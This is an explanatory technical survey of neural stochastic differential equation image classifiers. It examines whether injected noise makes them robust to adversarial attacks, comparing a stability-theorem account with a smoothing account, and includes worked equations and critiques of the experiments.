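# Neural Stochastic Differential Equation Classifiers and the Claim That Noise Makes Them Robust

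## What a neural SDE classifier is and how it is attacked

A neural SDE classifier is an image classifier whose hidden layers follow a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which describes a quantity that changes continuously under the influence of random noise. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2019) proposed the design in *Neural SDE* and claimed that the noise makes the network harder to fool with adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly so that the network misclassifies them. They support the claim with experiments and a stability theorem. Other researchers think the noise helps for a different reason, or that it mostly interferes with the attack used to test the network.

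### From residual blocks to a noisy differential equation

The starting point is the residual network (ResNet), a standard architecture for image recognition. Each block takes the hidden state h, the long vector of numbers that the network has computed from the image so far, and adds a learned correction to it:

$$h_{n+1} = h_n + f(h_n; w_n)$$

Here w_n denotes the weights of block n. The block only has to learn the change from one layer to the next, which the textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives as the origin of the name "residual". The formula is also one step of Euler's method for solving a differential equation, which moves a short way along the current slope and then recalculates the slope.

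Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, took that resemblance literally. If the number of blocks grows and the steps shrink, the limit is an ordinary differential equation (ODE) with a learned right-hand side,

$$\frac{dh(t)}{dt} = f(h(t), t; w),$$

in which t plays the role of depth. The image features go in as h(0), a numerical solver carries them to h(T), and a final layer reads the class off h(T). When Chen and colleagues swapped six residual blocks of a small network for such a neural ODE, the test error on MNIST (a set of handwritten digits) was 0.42% against 0.41% for the original, with 0.22 million parameters instead of 0.60 million.

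A neural ODE is deterministic, so the same image always produces the same output. Liu and colleagues regarded this as a gap, since ordinary networks often rely on injected noise to prevent overfitting and the neural ODE had nothing comparable. They added one term:

$$dh = f(h,t)\,dt + G(h,t)\,dB$$

The drift f is the learned deterministic part, as before. The diffusion G sets the size and shape of the noise, and B is Brownian motion.

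Brownian motion is easiest to picture as a running total of random draws. If the network's depth is divided into short steps of length Δt, each step adds an independent Gaussian draw with mean 0 and variance Δt. At depth t the total has variance t, regardless of the step length. The typical size of a draw is √Δt, which is much larger than Δt when the steps are short (0.1 when Δt is 0.01). If the draws instead shrank in proportion to Δt, their total would shrink to zero as the steps got finer.

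One run of these draws over the whole depth is a Brownian path, or noise path. To compute the hidden state along it, the usual recipe is the Euler–Maruyama method, which Higham (2001), in *An Algorithmic Introduction to Numerical Simulation of Stochastic Differential Equations*, introduces for readers without much probability theory. It is Euler's method with a random kick:

$$h_{k+1} = h_k + f(h_k,t_k)\,\Delta t + G(h_k,t_k)\sqrt{\Delta t}\;z_k, \qquad z_k \sim N(0,1)$$

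As a worked example, take a one-dimensional state that starts at 1, with drift f(h) = h, diffusion G(h) = 0.8h and Δt = 0.25, so that √Δt = 0.5. Each step then multiplies the state by 1 + 0.25 + 0.4z. Three steps give:

| Draws z | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, −1, 0.25 | 1.450 | 1.233 | 1.664 |
| −0.5, 1, −0.25 | 1.050 | 1.733 | 1.992 |
| no noise | 1.250 | 1.563 | 1.953 |

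The same input gives different outputs under two noise paths. A real network works the same way, but with thousands of coordinates and a convolutional network as f.

### The choice of noise

Liu and colleagues tried several forms of G. With additive noise the size of the kick does not depend on the hidden state, so every unit gets the same treatment whether its value is large or tiny. Multiplicative noise is proportional to the state, which means that a unit sitting at zero stays undisturbed. Dropout-type noise is proportional to the drift, and it disturbs a unit only while the network is busy changing it. (In the worked example f(h) = h, so the multiplicative noise there is also dropout-type. Additive noise of size 0.8, with the first row of draws, would end at 1.866 instead of 1.664.)

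*Deterministic versus stochastic dynamical classifiers* (2024) describes a later image classifier, also offered as a defence against adversarial attacks. Its designers built resting states, called attractors, into the dynamics, and its multiplicative noise fades as the state nears one of them.

The dropout-type term takes some deriving. Ordinary dropout switches units off at random during training. In a residual block it multiplies each coordinate of f by γ/p, where γ is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Note that p is the probability of keeping a unit. Dividing by p keeps the average update at f, and one can split the result into that average and a fluctuation:

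$$h_{n+1} = h_n + f(h_n) + f(h_n)\odot\left(\frac{\gamma}{p} - 1\right)$$

The symbol ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. The bracket has mean 0. Its variance is the variance of γ, which is p(1−p), divided by p², and that comes to (1−p)/p. Liu and colleagues replace the bracket with a Gaussian variable of the same mean and variance, √((1−p)/p) · z, and arrive at

$$dh = f(h,t)\,dt + \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}\; f(h,t)\odot dB$$

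With p = 0.8 the factor is √0.25 = 0.5.

The Gaussian noise has the same mean and variance as dropout but a quite different distribution. At p = 0.8, real dropout scales an update by either 1.25 or 0, whereas the Gaussian version scales it by 1 + 0.5z, which can take any value and is negative about 2% of the time, reversing the update. The variances also agree only when one residual block counts as one unit of time. If the solver instead takes ten steps of 0.1, with a fresh dropout mask at each, and f stays roughly constant, the total variance is only a tenth of the SDE's. As the steps get finer, the dropout noise disappears. The SDE is therefore better read as a noise model inspired by dropout than as dropout's continuous limit. This matters little for the robustness claim, but results for dropout do not automatically carry over to the SDE, or vice versa.

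### The network and its averaged answer

In the classifier that Liu and colleagues tested, a convolution block turns the image into a stack of feature maps, and the SDE block evolves those maps from time 0 to time T without changing their dimensions. Average pooling then condenses each map, and a linear classifier scores the classes. Most of the trainable weights are in the SDE block, where f is a stack of convolutions. The model has only 115,000 parameters for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. The noise starts after the first convolution block, so an attacker's changes to the pixels first pass through a deterministic layer.

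Ordinary dropout stops when training stops. Liu and colleagues leave the noise on at test time, run the same image through the network several times with a new Brownian path each time, and average the outputs. The quantity that they are estimating is

$$u(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,g(h(T)) \mid x\,\right],$$

where g is the final layer and the expectation runs over all noise paths. This is the averaged classifier. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *ResNets Ensemble via the Feynman-Kac Formalism to Improve Natural and Robust Accuracies*, reached the same object from another direction. They add Gaussian noise to the output of every residual block of an ordinary ResNet, treat this as an Euler–Maruyama scheme, and classify with the expected output.

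The averaged classifier u(x) is a deterministic function of the image, just as the expected value of a die roll is always 3.5 even though each roll is random. Once the weights and noise level are set, u(x) depends only on the image, so its decision boundaries are fixed. If an image lies close to a boundary, a small change to its pixels can move it across, as in a network without noise.

A user estimates u(x) by averaging a finite number of passes, so the estimate fluctuates. Its typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of passes. If the correct class's score has a standard deviation of 0.2 across passes, the average of ten passes has a standard deviation of about 0.06, and the average of a hundred has one of 0.02. This variation can change the predicted class for images near a decision boundary.

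Turning the noise off at test time takes less computation than averaging over noisy paths, but it gives a different classifier. Oganesyan, Volokhova and Vetrov (2020), in *Stochasticity in Neural ODEs*, point out that the average is an unbiased estimate of the expected prediction, while a single noise-free pass is biased because the prediction depends nonlinearly on the trajectory. (They treat the noise-free trajectory as the mean of the noisy ones, which strictly requires a linear drift; a nonlinear drift can be another source of bias.) The bias often does no harm. On a toy problem with two classes, their network scored 91.2% with one noisy pass, 92.7% with ten, and 92.6% with the noise off. But on Tiny ImageNet with data augmentation, the noise-free mode fell to 37.4%, while a plain neural ODE reached 50.1%. Anyone measuring robustness therefore has to state whether the attack targets a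 single noisy pass, an average of n passes, or the noise-free network.

### The attack

Most of this field's vocabulary comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). An adversarial example is a misclassified input that is very close to a correctly labelled image x. A set of allowed perturbations δ, fixed in advance, defines "very close". Two limits on δ are common. The ℓ∞ limit allows each pixel value to change by at most ε. The ℓ2 limit caps the total change, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes.

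The two limits allow different attacks. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, and a common ℓ∞ limit is 8/255, about 0.031. An attacker who changes every number by the full amount produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of 0.031 × √3072, or about 1.74. An ℓ2 limit of 1.74 would allow that faint change to the whole image, but it would also allow an attacker to change only three numbers from 0 to 1.

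An attack also depends on what the attacker is assumed to know. Wang and colleagues define a white-box attacker in the usual way, as one with access to the network's architecture and weights. A black-box attacker has neither, and often works by finding an image that fools another network and hoping it also fools the target. For a noisy network, the white-box definition must also cover the noise. The attacker knows the noise level but cannot know which Brownian path the network will draw when it classifies the finished image.

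Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard white-box attack. It uses the same gradient computation that trains networks, with the roles exchanged, so that the weights stay fixed and the pixels move in whatever direction increases the loss L. For the ℓ∞ limit one step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right)$$

Each step moves every pixel value by α in the direction that increases the classifier's loss, and then the projection Π clips any value more than ε from the original back to that limit. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mądry and colleagues, α was 2 and ε was 8 on the 0–255 scale. Four steps in the same direction would move a pixel value by the full ε, and a 20-step attack uses the remaining steps to adjust which pixels go up and which go down. The one-step version with α = ε is called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

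Each pass through a noisy network samples a new path, so each gradient reflects only one path. If the gradients differ a lot between paths, PGD's steps may not consistently increase the loss. The attacker can average the gradient over many draws before each step, which is called expectation over transformation (EOT), but this multiplies the number of passes by the number of draws.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still gets right after a stated attack of a stated size. The number means little without both details. Mądry and colleagues report that one CIFAR-10 network had 87.3% accuracy on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps, with the same ε for every attack. Robust accuracy under any one attack is therefore an upper limit on the share of images that the model would get right under every perturbation of that size, because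 an attack can miss a perturbation that would have worked. For a random classifier, the number of passes per image should also be reported.

That network owed its robust accuracy to adversarial training, which means training on attacked images generated afresh as training proceeds. Formally, one looks for the weights w that solve

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta}\, L(w, x+\delta, y)\right],$$

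with PGD standing in for the inner maximum. The difference can be very large. A digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained in the ordinary way scored 99.2% on clean MNIST images and 6.4% under FGSM with ε = 0.3, while an adversarially trained one kept 89.3% under their strongest PGD attack of the same size. Adversarial training is expensive, because each update needs several extra gradient computations, and it costs some clean accuracy. A defence that consisted of adding noise would be a bargain by comparison, which is a large part of the appeal of neural SDEs.

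Liu and colleagues report that their noisy networks keep more accuracy than a neural ODE under PGD attack on CIFAR-10 and two harder datasets. They describe the attack as ℓ∞ in the text but as ℓ2 in the caption of the results figure, so the perturbation sizes are hard to compare with those in other work. Liu, Xiao and colleagues still call the network "more resistant to adversarial and non-adversarial input perturbations" in the abstract of the conference version, *How Does Noise Help Robustness?* (2020).

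They explain the result by stability, meaning that the noise damps a perturbation as it passes through the network. Wang and colleagues instead propose that averaging over the noise smooths u(x), so that a tiny change to the image no longer produces a large change in the output. A sceptic would suspect gradient masking, in which the adversarial examples remain as close to the original images as ever, but PGD fails to find them because the noise spoils its gradients. All three explanations predict higher robust accuracy under ordinary PGD, so measuring it cannot distinguish between them or show whether the noise changes the decision function or only the attacker's gradients.

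## The case that noise stabilises the network

Liu and colleagues argue that a neural ODE has nothing to stop small errors from growing with depth. In one version of their abstract, they warn that a small perturbation of the input "could eventually blow up". They argue that adding the right kind of noise counteracts this growth, even though random kicks usually drive things apart. A one-dimensional equation is enough to show how.

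### How noise can shrink an error

The equation is

$$dx = x\,dt + \sigma x\,dB,$$

where x stands for a small error and σ sets the noise level. With σ = 0 the solution is x₀eᵗ. An error of 0.01 becomes 0.027 after one unit of depth and 1.48 after five. With σ above zero the noise is multiplicative, so each kick is proportional to the error that it hits.

A proportional gain and a proportional loss of the same size combine to give a net loss. Suppose a kick multiplies the error by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1, yet one kick of each kind leaves 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of the error, and ten of each leave about 6%. This happens because a small proportional kick a changes the logarithm of the error by roughly a − a²/2. The a terms average to zero over many kicks, but a² is never negative, so the −a²/2 terms accumulate.

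Itô's formula is the chain rule of calculus with this second-order part kept in. In ordinary calculus the square of a tiny step is negligible. A step of Brownian motion has variance Δt, so its square is on average as large as the time step itself and belongs in the sum. Here (dx)² contributes σ²x²dt, and therefore

$$d(\log x) = \frac{dx}{x} - \frac{(dx)^2}{2x^2} = \left(1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\right)dt + \sigma\,dB.$$

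The right-hand side no longer contains x, so one can add up the steps directly:

$$x(t) = x_0 \exp\left(\left(1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\right)t + \sigma B_t\right)$$

The typical size of B_t is √t, while the other term in the exponent is proportional to t, so at large depths the sign of 1 − σ²/2 determines whether the error grows or shrinks. If σ² is above 2 (σ above about 1.414), the error shrinks to zero with probability 1.

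Liu and colleagues print the exponent as (1 − σ²)t and put the threshold at σ above 1, having lost the factor of one half. The slip does little harm. Their simulation uses σ = 2.8, which is far above either threshold, and their own general result, derived below, gives σ² above 2 for this equation. But for noise levels between 1 and 1.414 the printed formula predicts decay where the error actually grows:

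| σ | Printed rate, 1 − σ² | Correct rate, 1 − σ²/2 | Median error at t = 1, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.72 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 1.97 |
| 1.2 | −0.44 | 0.28 | 1.32 |
| 1.414 | −1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | −3 | −1 | 0.37 |
| 2.8 | −6.84 | −2.92 | 0.05 |

The row for 0.8 is the noise level of the earlier worked example with three Euler–Maruyama steps, where noise slows the growth without stopping it. The last column gives the median because B₁ is as likely to be positive as negative. (The mean over all paths is a different matter. It grows as eᵗ whatever σ is, which will count when it comes to judging the theorem.)

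### Two images, one noise path

To carry this over to a network, Liu and colleagues run two copies of it side by side. One starts from the clean features h₀ and the other from h₀ + ε₀, where ε₀ is whatever remains of the attacker's change after the first convolution block. Both copies follow the same SDE. Subtracting one from the other gives an equation for the gap ε between them:

$$d\varepsilon = \big[f(h+\varepsilon,t) - f(h,t)\big]dt + \big[G(h+\varepsilon,t) - G(h,t)\big]dB$$

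Here f_Δ is the first bracket and G_Δ is the second. The subtraction works only if the same Brownian path drives both copies, since otherwise two different noise terms would remain. Liu and colleagues state this assumption. The analysis therefore compares a clean and an attacked image under identical noise, which is not how a user would encounter them. Whether that weakens the conclusion depends on how broadly the theorem applies.

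If ε is zero, both brackets are zero and ε stays at zero, so an unperturbed image gives an unperturbed output. Stability depends on whether an ε that starts very close to zero decays or grows, as it may grow until the final layer outputs a different class.

The equation also shows that noise can stabilise the network in this way only if it depends on the state. With additive noise, G(h+ε, t) equals G(h, t), so the second bracket is zero and the gap between the two copies receives no noise. Multiplicative noise, G = σh, leaves a second bracket of σε, which is the noise term of the toy equation. Dropout-type noise leaves one proportional to f(h+ε, t) − f(h, t), so the gap receives noise only in coordinates where the drift differs between the two states.

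### The stability theorem

With thousands of coordinates and a convolutional network as the drift, nobody can solve the perturbation equation as one solves the toy. One can still bound how fast its solutions grow. The quantity to bound is

$$\lambda = \limsup_{t\to\infty} \frac{1}{t}\log\lVert\varepsilon_t\rVert,$$

the sample Lyapunov exponent, which is the long-run growth rate of the perturbation along a single noise path. A value of −2 means that the perturbation eventually shrinks roughly as e^(−2t). If λ is negative along almost every path, for every starting perturbation, then the solution ε = 0 is almost surely exponentially stable. There is a weaker notion too, under which a small enough perturbation stays within a chosen bound with high probability, but Liu and colleagues prefer the exponential version because it comes with a rate.

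They assume that f and G grow at most linearly with the state and are Lipschitz, which means the difference between two outputs is at most a fixed multiple of the difference between the two inputs. These assumptions guarantee that the SDE has exactly one solution and that a nonzero perturbation never reaches zero, so its logarithm always exists.

The theorem itself comes from Xuerong Mao's textbook *Stochastic Differential Equations and Applications* (2007). It uses a Lyapunov function V(ε, t), a single non-negative number that measures how large the perturbation is. The squared length of ε is the usual choice. Suppose that there are constants p > 0, c₁ > 0, c₂ (of either sign) and c₃ ≥ 0 such that, for every nonzero ε,

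$$\begin{aligned} &(1)\quad c_1\lVert\varepsilon\rVert^p \le V\\ &(2)\quad \mathcal{L}V = \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \nabla V^{\top} f_\Delta + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(G_\Delta^{\top}\,\nabla^2 V\,G_\Delta\big) \le c_2 V\\ &(3)\quad \lVert\nabla V^{\top} G_\Delta\rVert^2 \ge c_3 V^2 \end{aligned}$$

Then, along almost every path,

$$\lambda \le -\frac{c_3 - 2c_2}{2p}.$$

Condition (1) ensures that V cannot become small while the perturbation stays large. In condition (2), ℒV is the average rate at which V changes, so c₂ caps V's average proportional growth. This cap can be positive, as it is in the application below. Condition (3) is unusual because it sets a minimum amount of noise, which must change V by at least a fixed proportion. When V is the squared length of ε, noise that changes only the direction of ε contributes nothing to the left-hand side.

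The proof repeats the toy calculation with log V in place of log x. Itô's formula and condition (2) give

$$\log V_t \le \log V_0 + c_2 t - \frac12\int_0^t \frac{\lVert\nabla V^{\top}G_\Delta\rVert^2}{V^2}\,ds + M_t,$$

where M_t is the accumulated random part, with mean zero. By condition (3) the integral is at least c₃t. M_t could in principle spoil the bound on some paths, but a standard inequality for such processes limits it, from some depth onwards on almost every path, to an arbitrarily small fraction of that same integral plus a term that grows only logarithmically. Dividing by t removes the logarithmic term and leaves a growth rate of at most c₂ − c₃/2 for log V. Condition (1) turns this into a rate for the perturbation, after division by p.

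Liu and colleagues add that the zero solution is almost surely exponentially stable if c₃ ≥ 2c₂. The inequality should be strict, since the bound on λ is only zero when c₃ = 2c₂. The toy equation with σ² = 2 meets this equality, and its solution, x₀exp(√2 B_t), keeps swinging between very large and very small values. The 2020 conference version leaves the theorem and proofs unchanged, including this inequality.

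### How much noise is enough

The result that does the explaining is a corollary for multiplicative noise with a single Brownian motion shared by all coordinates, so that each kick scales the whole hidden state up or down together. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the drift, which caps how fast the drift can pull two states apart. Take V = ‖ε‖². Its gradient is 2ε and its matrix of second derivatives is twice the identity, which gives

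$$\begin{aligned} \mathcal{L}V &= 2\varepsilon^{\top} f_\Delta + \sigma^2\lVert\varepsilon\rVert^2 \le (2L + \sigma^2)\,V\\ \lVert\nabla V^{\top} G_\Delta\rVert^2 &= \big(2\varepsilon^{\top}\sigma\varepsilon\big)^2 = 4\sigma^2V^2 \end{aligned}$$

The constants are therefore c₁ = 1, p = 2, c₂ = 2L + σ² and c₃ = 4σ². Inserting them in the theorem gives

$$\lambda \le -\frac{4\sigma^2 - 2(2L+\sigma^2)}{4} = L - \frac{\sigma^2}{2}.$$

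Any perturbation dies out along almost every path when σ² exceeds 2L. For the toy equation, where L = 1, this gives the same threshold as before, σ² above 2. In the calculation, noise adds σ² to the average growth of V but subtracts 2σ² from the growth of log V.

The corollary is a strong result given how little it assumes. It depends on the drift only through L, so it covers even a network whose weights amplify perturbations as fast as L permits. Perturbations in most directions of a trained network presumably grow more slowly than that, in which case less noise would be enough. The result also holds for any ε₀ the attacker chooses, because the bound on the rate applies to every starting perturbation.

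For this kind of noise one can even do without the limit of infinite depth. Itô's formula applied directly to log‖ε‖ gives

$$\lVert\varepsilon_t\rVert \le \lVert\varepsilon_0\rVert\,\exp\left(\left(L - \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\right)t + \sigma B_t\right)$$

at every depth t. Noise that is too weak to reach the threshold then still has some value. With L = 2 and no noise, a perturbation can grow by a factor of up to e² = 7.39 over one unit of depth. With σ = 1 the median of the bound is e^1.5 = 4.48, which is 39% lower, although σ² is only a quarter of what full stability requires.

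The partial effect is probably more relevant to real networks. Liu and colleagues doubt that the toy example carries over directly, because noise strong enough to suppress every perturbation would also destroy the features that the classifier needs. The corollary holds for starting differences of any size, so above the threshold the difference between a photograph of a cat and one of a truck would die out along with the attacker's perturbation. A working classifier therefore has to stay below the threshold, at least for the differences it uses to classify. Liu and colleagues do not report L for their trained networks, so it is hard to tell how far below.

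### The attack experiments

Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on CIFAR-10, on STL-10 (ten classes of somewhat larger photographs) and on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. On each, they compared a neural ODE with two neural SDEs, one with multiplicative noise and one with dropout-type noise, and plotted test accuracy under a PGD attack. The STL-10 and Tiny-ImageNet networks had roughly 2.4 and 2.5 million parameters, about twenty times as many as the CIFAR-10 network. Both neural SDEs were more resistant to the attack than the neural ODE, and dropout-type noise did better than multiplicative noise.

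The result goes in the direction the stability account predicts. The account explains the ranking of the two noise types less well, because the corollary covers only multiplicative noise. The proof does not extend directly to dropout-type noise, because condition (3) requires a minimum amount of noise for every nonzero ε, and dropout-type noise is zero wherever the drift is the same for both states.

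Liu and colleagues trained networks with additive noise for their tests on clean images but left them out of the attack experiment, where they would have been an informative control. The perturbation equation has no noise term when the noise is additive, so if the stability account is right, additive noise should give little protection beyond its effect on the trained weights. If it had protected the network as well as the other two types of noise did, something other than damping would have to be responsible.

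Liu and colleagues describe the attack as multi-step PGD but do not give the number or size of the steps, and it is unclear whether the limit was ℓ∞ or ℓ2. They also do not mention averaging gradients over noise paths. They name Carlini and Wagner's strong white-box attack as equally suitable, but report results only for PGD. They describe adversarial perturbations as the worst case within a small neighbourhood, "ignoring the suboptimality of optimization algorithms". This is often reasonable for a deterministic network, but a critic would want to check the quality of the optimisation when the network returns a different gradient on every pass.

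The network with dropout-type noise was already about three percentage points more accurate than the neural ODE on clean CIFAR-10 images, so damping would not be needed to explain a gap of that size under a weak attack.

A second experiment comes closer to testing the mechanism. Liu and colleagues recorded the hidden state of a CIFAR-10 image at each step of depth, did the same for an adversarial version found with PGD, and plotted the gap ε_t between the two against depth. The gap grows quickly in the neural ODE and much more slowly in the network with dropout-type noise.

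Slower accumulation fits the partial effect described above, but under the theorem the gap should decay exponentially above the threshold, so the plot is not evidence that the trained network is stable in the theorem's sense. The gap inside the network could also have stayed small without any damping from the noise, if noisy gradients led PGD to a less damaging direction for the SDE. Feeding both networks the same perturbation, or one found without relying on the noisy gradients, would have helped distinguish the two explanations. The experiment illustrates the mechanism on one sampled image but does not establish it.

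### Who has used the argument since

*Noisy Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) applies the same set-up to recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step and carry a hidden state along. The analysis again runs two copies on the same Brownian motion, differing only in their initial hidden state. It follows the difference between their hidden states and looks for conditions under which its sample Lyapunov exponent is negative. Instability is a practical problem in recurrent networks, and engineers often clip the gradients during training to contain it. The paper argues that building stability into the model works better. However, a recurrent network receives new data at every step, so an attacker who alters the sequence can keep adding to the difference, which is a harder case than a single disturbance at the start.

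*Exploiting Noise as a Resource for Computation and Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (2023) applies a similar approach to spiking networks, whose units communicate in discrete pulses as biological neurons do. It models a layer as a drift plus a diffusion, uses the same definition of almost sure exponential stability, and bounds the sample Lyapunov exponent. It interprets the result to mean that internal noise lets the network correct small errors faster. Both papers offer stability as an additional way of looking at robustness rather than as the explanation for it. Their theorems extend the mathematics to new architectures but do not independently check the results for the image classifier.

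The theorem has had less influence than one might expect on later papers about neural SDE classifiers themselves. Jha, Ewetz and colleagues, in *On Smoother Attributions using Neural Stochastic Differential Equations* (2021), cite Liu and colleagues and also claim a robustness benefit, but for attributions. An attribution scores each pixel's contribution to the network's decision, and these scores often change a lot when the image changes slightly. Jha and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet photographs. With the integrated gradients attribution method, they measured a sensitivity of 0.579 for the ordinary network and 0.450 for one trained with noise. With three other attribution methods, sensitivity was 7% to 18% lower for the network trained with noise.

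The theoretical argument from Jha and colleagues runs almost opposite to the stability theorem, because noise makes their perturbation bound larger. For a neural ODE, they bound the change in the output by the change in the input times e^(CT), where C caps the growth rate and T is the depth. For the noisy network during training, the factor is e^((C+N)T), with a positive N for the noise. They argue that the benefit comes from training, because the network must learn gentler underlying dynamics to reach the same accuracy despite the noise. This step is shaky, because comparing two upper bounds does not settle which actual change is larger, and because the proof requires equal accuracy, whereas they themselves observe that more noise lowers accuracy.

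They also computed the attributions with the noise switched off, so those attributions cannot have been steadier because noise damped a perturbation during the forward pass, which is the process the stability theorem describes. They do, however, describe a limit that also applies to the corollary above its threshold. A classifier normally has to enlarge some small differences between inputs to separate the classes, so they see a natural trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

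*Shaping Noise for Robust Attributions in Neural Stochastic Differential Equations* (2022), a follow-up by Jha, Ewetz and colleagues, concentrates the noise on the features with the highest attributions. Its theoretical support comes from the smoothing account of Wang and colleagues, and it does not use the stability theorem.

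## The case that noise smooths the decision function

Liu and colleagues examine whether the gap between two images shrinks as they pass through the network, while Wang and colleagues study the function that gives every possible image its score. They argue that a network is vulnerable when this function is irregular, meaning that it changes sharply between neighbouring inputs, and that noise helps because averaging over it evens out the irregularities.

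### Scores carried along trajectories

In a noise-free network with depth running from 0 to 1, let u(h, t) be the score that a state h at depth t will eventually receive for one class. At depth 1 only the final layer g remains, so u(h, 1) = g(h). At depth 0 the state is the input, so the function u(h, 0) is the classifier itself.

The eventual score of a state does not change as the state moves along its trajectory, because the rest of the computation is already determined. The chain rule turns that into an equation:

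$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + f(h,t)\cdot\nabla u = 0$$

This is a transport equation, the kind that describes dye carried by a current without mixing. The drift f corresponds to the current, and ∇u is the slope of the score in each direction.

The final layer, g, usually changes slowly with its input, but the drift stretches and folds this function. If the drift moves two neighbouring states a hundred times further apart between depth 0 and depth 1, the classifier can be a hundred times steeper there than g. Wang and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to this steepening. They describe training as a search for a drift that gives u(h, 0) the right value at every training image, which does not directly constrain its values between those images.

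### Noise adds diffusion

Now add noise of constant size, dh = f dt + σ dB, with an independent Brownian motion for each coordinate. A state no longer has one definite eventual score, only an expected one. Itô's formula gives the change in u along a noisy path:

$$du = \left(\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + f\cdot\nabla u + \tfrac12\sigma^2\Delta u\right)dt + \sigma\,\nabla u\cdot dB$$

Here Δu is the sum of the second derivatives of u over all coordinates. Its coefficient is the second-order term of a Taylor expansion, one half times the squared step σ²dt. Suppose that u makes the bracket zero at every state and depth and still equals g at depth 1. Only the random part remains, and its mean is zero, so the average value of u along a path stays constant. The value at the start therefore equals the average value at the end:

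$$u(h,0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,g(h(1)) \mid h(0)=h\,\right]$$

This is the Feynman–Kac formula, and its right-hand side is the averaged classifier. The bracketed equation is a convection–diffusion equation. Its new term, which also describes how heat spreads through a solid, lowers the solution's peaks and raises its dips.

Solving such an equation on a grid is impractical in thousands of dimensions, but the formula provides a way to estimate the solution by running the noisy network repeatedly. A grid is feasible in two dimensions, and Wang and colleagues used one to solve the equation on a unit square with a random drift and random final scores. The solution was highly irregular at σ = 0, smoother at σ = 0.01, and smoother still at σ = 0.1. They warn that the smoother classifier might be less accurate on clean images.

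On this account, a defender has to protect u, the network's average output over all noise paths. A perturbation that fools the network on one path doesn't cause a misclassification if the average still favours the right class.

### A step function under noise

The simplest case has one dimension, no drift, and a final layer that gives a score of 1 to positive states and 0 to the rest. An input x ends at x + σB₁, so its expected score is the probability that this sum is positive:

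$$u(x,0) = \Phi\left(\frac{x}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \text{maximum slope} = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The infinitely steep step has become a ramp.

| | No noise | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum slope | infinite | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Score at x = 0.05 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Score at x = 0.2 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| Score at x = 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

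A shift of 8/255 (about 0.031) can change the noise-free score from 1 to 0. With noise at σ = 0.1, the same shift changes the score by at most 0.13, and at σ = 0.5 by at most 0.03.

However, noise also makes predictions uncertain for inputs close to the boundary. Each pass here returns either 0 or 1, so a user has to estimate the majority from a finite number of passes. At a score of 0.69, the average is two standard errors above one half after about 23 passes, but at 0.54 this takes more than 600.

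However, a gentler slope does not by itself make a classifier more robust, because the boundary has not moved. An input at x = 0.03 still changes class when an attacker shifts it by 0.031, whatever the noise level, since the score's margin over one half has shrunk along with the slope.

Smoothing helps when the irregularity is thin. Suppose the final layer gives a score of 1 everywhere except on a strip of width 0.05, where the score is 0. Without noise, an attacker can change the decision by pushing an image into the strip. With σ = 0.1, the averaged score in the middle of the strip is 0.80, so the strip no longer changes the decision. Noise removes any isolated strip narrower than about 1.35σ. If adversarial examples mostly occupy thin regions, averaging should eliminate many of them, but it would also eliminate thin regions where the network was right.

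### Averaging instead of damping

The step example also shows how this account differs from the stability account. With σ = 0.1 and a fixed Brownian path where B₁ = 0.5, every input moves by 0.05, so the classifier is still an infinitely steep step, now at x = −0.05. The distance between any two inputs stays the same because additive noise does not damp perturbations, as the perturbation equation of Liu and colleagues implies. The smoothness comes entirely from averaging over many Brownian paths, which put the step in different places.

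With multiplicative noise the situation is reversed. If dh = σh dB, the state at depth 1 is x·exp(σB₁ − σ²/2). The median gap between two inputs shrinks by a factor of exp(−σ²/2), as the stability account requires. But the state never changes sign, so the averaged classifier is still an infinitely steep step at zero. The diffusion term is now ½σ²h² times the second derivative of u, and it vanishes at h = 0. (The same noise would smooth a boundary at h = 1.)

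*Convection-Diffusion Equation* (Wang, Bao and Shi, 2024) gives the diffusion coefficient of dropout-type noise for each coordinate as (1−p)/(2p) times the squared drift, so the noise smooths only where the drift is nonzero. The paper also shows that randomized smoothing, the method that can give a proven safe radius, fits the same equation, with all the diffusion at the input and none inside the network.

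Liu and colleagues did not include additive noise in their attack experiment. Testing it would help distinguish the two accounts, because only the smoothing account implies that it would protect the network.

### Two theorems about the slope

Wang and colleagues support the smoothing account with two theorems. The first is a standard result that Wang and colleagues take from a 1968 monograph on parabolic equations. If the drift is Lipschitz, g is bounded and σ is at most 1, then

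$$|u(x+\delta,0) - u(x,0)| \le C\left(\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)^{\alpha}$$

for some α > 0, where C depends on the dimension, the size of g and the size of the drift. In the step example α is 1 and C is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40.

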